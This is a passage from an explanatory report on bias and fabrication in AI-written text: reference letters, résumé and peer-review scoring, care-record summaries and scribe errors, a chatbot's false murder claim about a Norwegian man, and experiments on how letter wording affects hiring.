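A study this small could also miss real differences. With 30 pairs, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.53 standard deviations. Wan and colleagues found a gap in agentic sentences about half that size in GPT-3.5's letters, which a study with 30 pairs would detect only about a quarter of the time. However, the null result for agentic words is more informative than this suggests. The published means and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 percentage points in women's favour to 0.3 points in men's, which is about one agentic word either way in a 307-word letter.

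GPT-5 wrote very similar letters for Hannah and Eric, at least as far as counting words can show. The result covers only two gendered names, one model and one specialty. A systematic review cited by Mao and colleagues found no significant bias against women in human-written letters for orthopaedic surgery either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no racial or sex disparity when open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) assessed pain, and called that result "a statement about a task, not about the models". The same caution applies to the letters.

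### Race, and the models of 2026

*Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, a study presented in April 2026 at the annual meeting of the American Educational Research Association, varied race, which Mao's prompts did not. The researchers had ChatGPT write letters for fictional students whose names suggested different genders and races. They also varied the qualities in the prompt, using ones that people tend to see as masculine ("analytical"), ones seen as feminine ("kind"), and mixtures of both. They analysed the letters with word lists and by theme, and asked faculty members to guess each applicant's race and gender without seeing the name.

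According to the abstract, the letters differed "based on subtle details, such as last name". The abstract gives no effect sizes and does not specify which version of ChatGPT wrote the letters, so the finding is little evidence about newer models. A difference between two letters is also weak evidence, because ChatGPT chooses words partly at random and two letters for the same student would differ too. To show skew, letters for different surnames must differ more than repeated letters for one surname do.

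As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of reference letters, performance reviews or biographies written by a model released that year.

Results from earlier models give little reason to assume steady improvement. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had 12 models invent 10,000 people each, then compared the occupations each model gave to men and to women. It added up the differences across the most common occupations, so a lower total means more equal treatment. GPT-5 nano scored 54, the same as the much older GPT-4, while GPT-5 mini did far worse than either. So two models of the same generation from the same company can differ more than models two years apart.

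### When models judge people

Researchers have tested how newer models judge people more often than how they write about them. Many of the tests of judgment find a bias in favour of women.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, 2026) converted 60 real, anonymised résumés to the standard Japanese format. Five models then scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 women's names and 12 men's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. The effect, divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences, was 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the newest of the five), 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3. The effect for Llama 3.3 70B was not significant, although the abstract reports a significant effect in all five models.

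The same preference appears in English-language tests. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between paired résumés for 70 professions, and nearly all the models favoured women. Models may also favour women when judging a person's work. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), models from several developers approved 70.6% of code submissions by women and 62.9% of those by men. The women's and men's code was similar in measured quality but not identical, so this is weaker evidence than a name-swap test.

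Models can be harsher on men when there is something to criticise. In tests of 1,298 personal conflicts, ten models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, blamed men more strongly than women for the same misconduct and used more punitive language about them, according to *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026). This could matter more for performance reviews, which must include criticism, than for reference letters, which rarely do, but nobody has shown that it carries over to reviews of employees.

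A popular explanation is overcorrection, in which training on human ratings may lead models to favor women when they could appear to discriminate against them. This fits the résumé scores, but it remains a guess because these studies did not compare the same model before and after such training.

It is also an incomplete explanation, because the same model can favour women on one task and men on another. GPT-4o had the strongest preference for women in the Japanese test, but *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found that it favoured papers by men in every field when choosing references for scientific manuscripts. The Claude models in that study favoured whichever gender was in the majority among the candidate papers.

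For the same résumé, the direction of gender bias can depend on the question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, whether they would hire a candidate and what they would pay. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average, although the overall gap was under three cents on the dollar.

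The effect of gender also depends on the occupation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a language model score more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican résumés, switching only the name and the stated gender. Women applying to drive trucks scored higher when the researchers presented them as men, and men applying to be nurses or primary school teachers scored higher when presented as women. An average over all jobs could hide these opposite effects.

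Results for race also conflict. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit in which models rated both women and people of colour above White men. Claims that AI is biased against a particular group should therefore specify the model and the task.

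### When models supply the facts

Most of these tests kept the résumé the same and asked the model to judge it. When people instead ask a model to write a letter or biography without specifying the facts, it still tends to describe women less favorably than men.

In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 résumés for each gender, using 16 women's and 16 men's names and 54 occupations. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that the women's résumés described younger and less experienced people. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the résumés, it gave the women's lower marks. This is consistent with the audits that found a preference for women, because here ChatGPT had written weaker careers into the women's résumés before scoring them.

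In *Automating inequality?*, a larger study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with a randomly assigned gender in each prompt. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time after the researchers removed explicit references to gender, whereas guessing would be right about half the time.

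An accuracy of 81% shows that the texts differ by gender, but not that one gender's are worse. It also suggests that counting words from ready-made lists, as Mao's study did, could miss patterns that a trained classifier would find. The résumé prompts also left more for the models to invent. When the researchers supplied specific education and experience, some of the differences in the writing shrank.

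SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) describes the biases in that study as accumulating from the writing of a résumé to the shortlist. The average gap in screening scores was nevertheless close to zero, because women's losses in some male-dominated occupations were offset by their gains in some female-dominated ones.

### How small changes move the result

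If a model had a fixed bias, slightly rewording a test should not change the answer much. Gao and Kreiss (2025) checked this in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* with six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. They gave the models a physical attribute, such as "strong" or "bald", and recorded how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they" for the person. Some prompts mentioned gender, and some were worded as instructions rather than as sentences to complete.

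They measured the change between two wordings as

change = ½ × (|he₁ − he₂| + |she₁ − she₂| + |they₁ − they₂|)

where each term is the share of probability that a pronoun receives under wording 1 or wording 2. Suppose a model gives "he" 70%, "she" 20% and "they" 10% under one wording, and 30%, 25% and 45% under another. The change is then ½ × (40 + 5 + 35) = 40 percentage points, meaning that 40% of the probability has moved from one pronoun to another. In the real tests, the average for most models was about 50%.

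When a prompt mentioned gender or looked like a test question, the models used "he" less and "they" more. When Gao and Kreiss reworded two published bias tests to make gender more prominent, some of the original results reversed. One simple explanation is that training text about gender bias tends to use neutral pronouns, and the models reproduce that style when a prompt resembles it. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models know they are being tested.

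Pronoun tests are very different from reference letters, but the finding is a reason to doubt audits whose prompts state the subject's gender or race outright. Those prompts may trigger cautious wording that an ordinary request would not. Mao's prompts gave only a name and pronouns, which is closer to how a surgeon would write a prompt.

Wording elsewhere in the prompt can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the language of job advertisements in tests of several open-weight models. The models favoured non-White candidates over White ones when an advertisement used inclusive language, but penalised non-White candidates when it used "cultural fit" language.

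Name-swap tests keep the wording of the request constant, so they cannot detect another source of skew, the requester's writing style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reworded real workplace requests to a chatbot to include features that research associates with women's writing. These changes affected the length, complexity, formality and style of the output more than explicit markers such as names did. If that holds for reference letters, two professors could give the same facts about the same student and receive different letters because they write differently.

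### Prestige in generated peer reviews

A scientist's university affects generated peer reviews in a consistent way, while the effects of gender keep changing direction. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. Each prompt contained the full paper and one author, whom the researchers assigned to one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. Changing the university should not have changed a paper's rating out of 10, because the paper itself stayed the same.

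The results for five of the models on accepted papers show how often the author's university changed the rating:

| Model | Higher rating with a highly ranked university | Higher rating with a lower-ranked university | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
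| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favoured highly ranked universities, for both accepted and rejected papers, but the rating usually stayed the same. The effect on decisions was modest even for QwQ 32B, one of the more susceptible models. It moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when the author came from a highly ranked university, compared with 17.5% for a lower-ranked one. Prestige therefore accounts for about four in every hundred rejected papers, and most of the changes had nothing to do with it.

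Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that the models also hide a much stronger bias. Besides the rating that a model printed, they calculated a "soft" rating from the probabilities it gave to every possible score:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

Here r is each possible score and P(r) is its probability. If a model assigns a probability of 70% to a 6 and 30% to a 7, it prints a 6, but its soft rating is 6.3. Ministral 8B rated the highly ranked university higher in only 4.3% of comparisons using printed ratings, but in 68.6% using soft ratings.

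The jump is less dramatic than it looks because soft ratings have two decimal places, so a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as a win and ties almost disappear. Excluding ties, the highly ranked university won 74% of comparisons on printed ratings and 72% on soft ones. The soft ratings show that the preference is widespread but don't show that it is large.

Sometimes the preference appears in the text of the review. A review by Gemini listed the author's affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it might mean limited resources. Another review called it "a good sign" that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon. A human referee reading such a draft could spot and delete these sentences, but would have no such clue when prestige affected only the score.

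The models also gave higher ratings to senior researchers than to undergraduates, and to authors with 100 publications at leading venues than to authors with none. Gender had smaller and less consistent effects. For example, GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women, and Gemini favoured men only in some comparisons.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found the same preference for prestige outside computer science. They had GPT-4o-mini act as both journal editor and referee for ten recent papers from the physical, biological and social sciences. They first had to disguise the papers, because the model had recognised from the text who wrote six of the ten. They then attributed each paper to authors with 40 different names at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities nearby, and collected 402,500 responses.

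A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the referee's by 0.6%, which is less than one point on a score of 85 out of 100. The referee recommended rejection for 7.2% of submissions from these universities, compared with a baseline of 6.7%. The model rarely rejected the papers, since all ten had already been published in a leading journal. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers, but they did not test any. The estimates are precise for these ten papers because the model gave so many responses, but they are much weaker evidence about papers in general.

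Unlike Mao's study, this one corrected its many subgroup comparisons for multiple testing. It used the Holm method, which starts from the smallest p-value and applies a slightly looser threshold at each step. Black authors at prestigious universities seemed to face more recommendations to reject (p = 0.027), but the p-value rose to 0.914 after correction. The editor's lower scores for less prestigious universities remained significant in all three areas of science. Several small effects of gender and race also remained significant. For example, the editor scored women slightly lower at both kinds of university, by 0.3% or less. The clearest of these effects was in the referee's assessments, where women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6% in quality scores and 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject.

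Human referees favour prestige too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for those from top institutions. Neither peer-review audit had people judge the same manuscripts, so it is unknown whether the models are more biased than human referees. Both audits used models from 2024 or early 2025.

Howell and colleagues then asked another small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write CVs for the same fictional scientists, given only a name, a field and a university. Gender had changed the peer-review scores by at most 0.3% on average, but in the CVs 54.6% of the men had tenure, compared with 31.1% of the women. That gap is nearly twice as wide as the real one among full-time US faculty, where 53.7% of men and 40.8% of women have tenure. The model also gave tenure more often to scientists at prestigious universities,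 although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive universities. A request for a biography that gives little more than a name and a job title invites the same guesses.

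## How do false or missing facts enter a person's biography or file?

Writers in health and social care usually give the model detailed source material, such as a recorded conversation or pages of earlier notes, but the draft can still invent facts, omit them or change how serious they sound. Suppose a social worker notes that an 84-year-old woman has fallen twice since March, cannot wash without help and sometimes forgets to eat. A generated summary might add that she has dementia or leave out the falls. It might also say she needs "some support with personal care", which is true but milder than the original note, or make her situation sound worse by changing "sometimes forgets to eat" to "neglects herself".

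### Why omissions are harder to notice

Anyone who knows the woman can object to a fabricated diagnosis, but to find a missing fall, a reviewer has to go back to the notes and ask whether each fact belongs in the summary. Because a summary is meant to leave out most facts, the reviewer has to judge which ones matter as well as check which are true. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice tools in healthcare, makes the same distinction between transcribing speech, which requires fidelity, and deciding what a record can safely omit, which requires judgment. A softened fact is also easy to miss because the sentence is true, though understated.

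Automated checks can also miss omissions. Wan and colleagues checked reference letters sentence by sentence, a method that would pass a letter that left out the subject's main achievement. Checking whether each fact in the source appears in the draft would flag most of a long record as missing.

When people compare drafts with their sources, they usually find more omissions than fabrications. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) found this in notes drafted by an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (2026) summarises two other evaluations with the same result, by Song and colleagues and by Grolleau and colleagues. The exception is *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, which tested a scribe that used video as well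 as sound.

| Documents | System | Fabricated or wrong | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 356 notes of clinic visits | Ambient scribe | 41 notes | 64 notes |
| 50 clinical notes (Song) | Model built on Llama 3 8B | 1 | 6 |
| 100 clinical summaries (Grolleau) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 summaries | 25 summaries |
| 2,160 items in simulated medication histories | Scribe with video | 36 items | 10 items |

The medication histories probably differ because they work like a form. Every drug has a name, a strength and a dose, so a blank would stand out and the tool tends to enter something. In one case it recorded a prawn allergy as "no known allergies". The researchers counted this as a wrong entry, but it affects a later reader in the same way as an omission, since nothing would prompt a nurse to ask about prawns.

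Fabrications were less common than omissions in the clinic notes but more often potentially dangerous. Nine of the 41 notes with fabrications had errors rated as a potentially serious or imminent risk if no clinician corrected them, compared with 7 of the 64 notes with omissions. About two-thirds of all the notes raised no concerns.

A low error rate per sentence can still affect many documents. Asgari and colleagues checked 12,999 sentences in generated clinical notes and found that 1.47% were hallucinated, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They judged 44% of those errors significant enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management. If errors occurred independently, the probability that a note of 20 sentences contained at least one would be

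P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about one note in four. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would make the true share lower, but it would still be well above 1.47%.

### From a conversation to a case file

Many British social workers now record conversations and let software draft the case notes. Typically, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. A mistake in the transcript can therefore enter the note as a fact.

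Speech recognition software can also invent statements. In a 2024 example from the Associated Press, republished by the Pulitzer Center, a speaker said haltingly that a woman's father had died not long after he remarried, and OpenAI's transcription program, Whisper, produced "She does die at 65". Allison Koenecke and Mona Sloane examined thousands of short recordings and judged nearly 40% of the invented passages harmful or concerning because they could misrepresent the speaker.

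In August 2026 the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Guillaud (2026) reports in *La transcription automatique en ses limites* that patients often spotted the errors.

The most detailed account for social care is *Scribe and Prejudice?* (February 2026), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Co-author Oliver Bruff presented the work in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used AI transcription tools, and also spoke to managers and technical experts. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care, the social workers came from 17 local authorities in England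 and Scotland, and the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025.

In their most serious example, reported in Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026), one social worker said the tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had mentioned nothing of the kind. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, writes that such warnings have appeared in official records. But in Bruff's account of this case, the social worker noticed the error and removed it before the note entered the council's system.

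The other two faults also came up in the interviews. In some drafts, remarks about the weather or someone's pets obscured what mattered, such as a child's distress at intense arguments between the parents. Another social worker called the tool's language about children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Bruff attributes this to the models reproducing the language of their training data, which can be more dehumanising than good social work practice allows.

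Even so, most of the social workers liked the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, which could save several hours a week, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Some told the researchers that they could work roughly nine to five for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they didn't have to take notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that staff in the council's pilot had saved up to nine hours a week on average.

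The study gives no error rate, and interviews could not have produced one because social workers can only report the errors they noticed. Interviews are likely to reveal a false suicide warning but miss a fall that the tool left out of a note. None of the social workers reported uncorrected errors in their own records, though some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' work. The councils' own evaluations don't provide an error rate either, because they mostly measure time saved. Imogen Parker (2026), an associate director at the Institute, says the tools' drafts may be as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's own notes. Testing that would require comparing both kinds of note with the same conversations.

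A study in Austrian nursing homes came closer to observing errors directly. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype that drafted notes from 40 recordings of real conversations between care workers and residents. All the summaries contained useful information, but they also included inaccurate or irrelevant content. Some of the problems were incorrect inferences, which go beyond what was said but are still based on it. For example, a model might record that a resident has a poor appetite because she said she wasn't hungry that day.

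These tools are already widespread. Parker reports that one of them was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. In September 2026, Hilborne's *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* reported a warning that social workers' use of the tools was affecting the integrity of written documents and posed significant risks for family justice. Two months later, the British government published guidance meant to help more care services use AI (Department of Health and Social Care, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*, 2026).

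### The same needs, summarised differently

Parker suggests that a low-level but persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder for a social worker to spot than a plainly false statement. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested for such a bias using real records of older people from a London local authority.

The records were "pen portraits", in which social workers described a person's needs at an assessment. Rickman chose portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed those that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as ones mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 then produced a version of each text that changed only the gender, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman kept the 617 pairs whose sentences matched in number and length.

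Four models summarised both versions at six length settings: Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, released by Meta and Google in 2024, and two older models from 2019, BART and T5. That made

617 records × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths = 29,616 summaries

or 14,808 pairs. (Some press reports, including Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care*, mistakenly give 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

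Rickman then counted words on several themes. Because the paired records used these words equally often, any gap had to arise in the summaries:

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
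| Subjective judgments | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma used 4.7% more physical health words and 8.1% more mental health words for men than for women, and both gaps remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Rickman also reports that Gemma's summaries used more subjective language for men, but the counts are almost equal. BART and T5 showed scattered differences. In one pair of BART summaries, only the woman's included a sentence about her making "unwise decisions" about her care.

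Gemma's average gap was small. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the men's contained about one extra physical health word in every five or six summaries. The gap was much larger for some words. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite" more for women, often in sentences about how well they managed despite their impairments.

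The two summaries in a pair could differ a great deal. In one pair, the man's summary included a hospital visit after a fall and treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the otherwise identical woman's included only "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was described as having a "complex medical history" and the woman as "living alone in a town house". Rickman chose these pairs as illustrations, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence. It appeared again when Rickman repeated the test on about 400 synthetic case notes.

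Part of the gap came from how Gemma opened its summaries. It often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" and a man's by describing him directly. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in the women's summaries and 2,726 times in the men's. Describing the document leaves less room in a short summary for the person's health, which may explain some of the omissions.

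Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms to find out whether Gemma was leaving out women's illnesses or inventing men's. Across all four models, only 18 terms appeared in a summary but not in the record, far too few to explain the gap, so omission was the main cause. The search would not have caught other kinds of invented facts, such as daily visits from a daughter.

Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, but the bias probably worked against women. Care services depend on need, so a bleaker description can help someone in a care assessment, though it would count against them in a reference letter. A simple test of tone would therefore have been misleading here.

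It would also be very hard to notice when reading one file at a time. In the clinic notes described earlier, the evaluation recorded bias in 4 of 356 notes. That doesn't rule out a pattern like Gemma's, because "she has a medical history of type 2 diabetes" looks biased only when compared with a summary that describes the same history as complex.

Google responded that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the model was already in its third, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. That is a fair reason not to apply the result to Google's current models. Digital Health points out that it is unclear which models councils use. Gemma and Llama 3, two small models of the same period, gave different results, so a buyer cannot assume that one model's result applies to another. A clean result on one task also does not guarantee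 a clean result on another, since Llama 3 8B favoured men in Wan and Chang's reference letters.

### Crimes that never happened

When someone asks a chatbot who a person is, the chatbot may have no document to summarise. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what information it had about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The story was false, but it included true details, such as the city where he was born, according to Agence Europe's *European NGO NOYB files complaint targeting ChatGPT for its defamatory results*. Those details made clear that the text was about him and not a namesake, and they could make a stranger more likely to believe the rest.

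Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, searched newspaper archives and other sources and found no real events behind the accusation. On 20 March 2025, noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate (noyb, 2025). It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to prevent such errors.

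In an earlier case, in 2024, noyb complained about a wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data but could block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. This is because a language model has no entry for Holmen or anyone else that an engineer could edit. What it learned in training is spread across billions of numerical settings. A company can filter the output, retrain the model or give it better text to work from.

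ChatGPT no longer produces the story about Holmen, and the change seems to come from better text. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped because it can now search the web. The Irish data protection authority had taken over as lead regulator for the complaint by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in about November 2026.

Heise online describes another case, in which a chatbot confused a long-serving court reporter with the cases he had covered and presented him as a criminal. The cause is easier to see in this case because his name had appeared beside descriptions of crimes for years. A model trained on those articles learns to associate his name with the crimes, and it can fail to distinguish who committed them from who wrote about them. The same error could happen to lawyers, police officers and victims.

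### Who is most at risk?

Holmen had no such association with crime, but a model is likely to know little about a private person, and that makes fabrication more likely. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, measured this for scientists. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who had written them. They scored each answer with an error rate that counts both inventions and omissions:

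error rate = (H + U) ÷ (M + H + U)

Here M is the number of correct names, H the number of invented names and U the number of real authors missing from the answer. If a paper has four authors and the model gives three of them plus one invented name, the error rate is (1 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 40%.

For papers with at most two citations, the average error rate exceeded 98% for all three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. For the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The odds of an error fell by roughly a third with each doubling of a paper's citations. Zhong and colleagues used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data, and found that highly cited papers appear more often in two large public collections of training text.

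The models also tended to pad author lists to a typical length. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were invented. They also left out real authors, especially those lower on the list. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5% of the time.

GPT-4o often had some of the information it failed to produce. When the researchers showed it four possible author teams, it picked the right one far more often than chance, even for the least cited papers. These error rates are also higher than people would see in everyday use, because the prompt gave the models no way to decline and they could not search the web.

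A separate analysis asked whether the invented names favoured some ethnic groups. Zhong and colleagues compared the ethnic mix of invented names with that of real authors using Cramér's V, which for two groups is

V = √(χ² ÷ n)

where χ² measures how far the two distributions differ and n is the number of names. V is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Counting every appearance of an invented name, V was between 0.031 and 0.035, which is very small. Chinese names, for instance, made up 16.2% of real author listings and 17.3% of the invented ones.

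Counting each distinct name only once gave a somewhat larger V of 0.09 to 0.10. In that count, English and other Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common among invented names as among real authors, Korean names were 1.4 to 1.8 times as common, and Russian names were only 0.60 to 0.67 times as common. These differences did not split neatly between majority and minority groups. The analysis inferred ethnicity from surnames, which is unreliable for individuals, and it covers the names that models make up, not the people they make false claims about. The results are evidence against the general claim that fabrication falls heavily on particular ethnic groups, but they cannot show whether a model would accuse some groups of crimes more often than others.

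The fabrications show no clear gender pattern either. Of the 18 medical terms invented in Rickman's summaries, 11 were about women and 7 about men. If each term were equally likely to be about a woman or a man, a split at least that uneven would occur about 48% of the time.

The evidence of unequal risk is stronger for differences in how people speak. Bruff notes that transcription tools can perform worse for people with unfamiliar accents, a speech impediment or English as a second language. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors, 10 in relaying the patient's words and 10 in relaying the clinician's. One scribe carried 11 errors into the clinical note, 8 from the patient's words and 3 from the clinician's. The other carried 12, 10 from the patient's words and 2 from the clinician's.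 The interpreter's omissions led to gaps in the note more often than the interpreter's additions led to false statements. In one consultation, the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well.

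## Does the wording change the decision that follows?

Skewed wording deprives someone of a job or a place only if the text differs between people with the same record, the difference changes the reader's opinion of them, and that change is large enough to alter the decision. Name-swap tests check only whether the text differs.

Because each step depends on the one before, a weak step limits the harm. For a single kind of phrase, the average loss to a group is

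average loss = (q₁ − q₂) × e

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of documents that contain the phrase in the two groups, and e is the effect of the phrase on a reader's score or decision. A phrase can badly hurt the person it describes and still explain little of the gap between groups, if it is almost as common in both.

### One sentence in an otherwise identical letter

Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018), in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, asked 305 US professors to rate an applicant for a junior faculty post from a one-page letter. The letters differed only in the applicant's gender and in one sentence, which was either a plain endorsement or one of four kinds of doubt-raiser. The professors rated the applicant's competence in research from 1 to 7:

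| Sentence in the letter | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Plain endorsement: will be "a solid independent researcher" | 3.78 |
| Irrelevant detail: skis and enjoys photography | 3.96 |
| Faint praise: will become "better than average" | 3.52 |
| Hedge: the writer is "uncertain" about the applicant's potential to be one of the best | 3.43 |
| Open criticism: lacks the skills to be the best researcher the reader has seen | 2.89 |

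Open criticism lowered the rating by 0.89 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect for one sentence. Madera and colleagues report that the hedge also lowered ratings significantly. This is doubtful, because the averages differ by 0.35 points, which gives a t of only about 1.6 with about 50 professors in each group. The choice of sentence had no significant effect on ratings of teaching, and it affected men and women about equally.

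The team also examined 624 real letters for psychology posts. Open criticism appeared in 14% of the letters for women and 10% of those for men, and hedges appeared in 20% and 15% respectively. If both effects from the experiment apply to real letters, women lose an average of 0.04 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.35 ≈ 0.05 points relative to men on the seven-point scale. The few applicants whose letters contain open criticism lose much more. But the professors only gave ratings and did not choose whom to interview. Chatbots tend towards praise, so they may rarely write criticism this blunt.

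Audits of generated letters have most often looked for skew in communal wording, but the evidence that this wording affects decisions is weaker. Madera, Hebl and Martin found in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* that applicants whose letters described them in more communal terms scored lower on hireability. Something else about those applicants could explain this correlation.

### Ability or effort

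Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a decision in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*. They showed 514 academic economists a short profile of a job candidate called either Julia or Thomas, with three versions of the closing paragraph of a reference letter. The versions differed in three sentences, which stressed ability ("bright and creative"), effort ("extremely hardworking") or neither. The economists picked the version most likely to make them offer an interview. For Julia, 61% picked the ability version and 21% the effort version, compared with 56% and 26% for Thomas.

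In a second experiment, people with university degrees acted as recruiters. Each hired one of three online candidates and earned more if that candidate did well in a quiz. The three candidates were the same gender but had different letters. When the candidates were women, 61% of recruiters hired the one with the ability letter, compared with 55% when they were men.

Readers clearly prefer praise for ability when they have to choose, but both experiments forced that choice and gave recruiters little other information. When the economists rated each letter separately for how likely they were to invite the candidate, the median was 9 out of 10 for all three letters. The wording would seldom have kept such a strong candidate from getting an interview, though it might matter for a weaker one.

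Other participants acted as referees and chose which letter to send. By matching referees with recruiters at random, Hochleitner and colleagues could follow the effect from the choice of letter to the outcome. They split the hiring gap between women and men into two parts:

total gap = gap between women and men with the same letter + gap caused by different letters

In the experiment with economists, recruiters favoured women over men with the same letter by 3.1 percentage points, but women's weaker letters reduced that advantage by 2.0 points, to 1.1. In the online experiment, women's letters added 1.0 point to their advantage. The letters therefore had opposite effects in the two experiments, and in neither did referees as a whole choose significantly different letters for men and women.

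The effect of the letters differed between referees in a way the averages don't show. Letters from economists who didn't know the research on gender in their profession lowered women's outcomes by 7.4 points, while letters from those who did know it raised them by 4.2.

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) report a field experiment in which gendered language in recommendation letters led to discrimination in hiring for science and technology jobs. According to Hochleitner and colleagues, that part of the work relied on language models to illustrate the effect.

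The contrasts in the Madera and Hochleitner experiments are also much stronger than the typical skew in generated letters. Researchers wrote the experimental sentences to stress a single quality or doubt. In the letters GPT-3.5 wrote for Wan and Chang, the average gender gap was about one agentic sentence in 20. The experiments show that wording can influence readers, but not that a gap this small does.

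### Letters and first jobs

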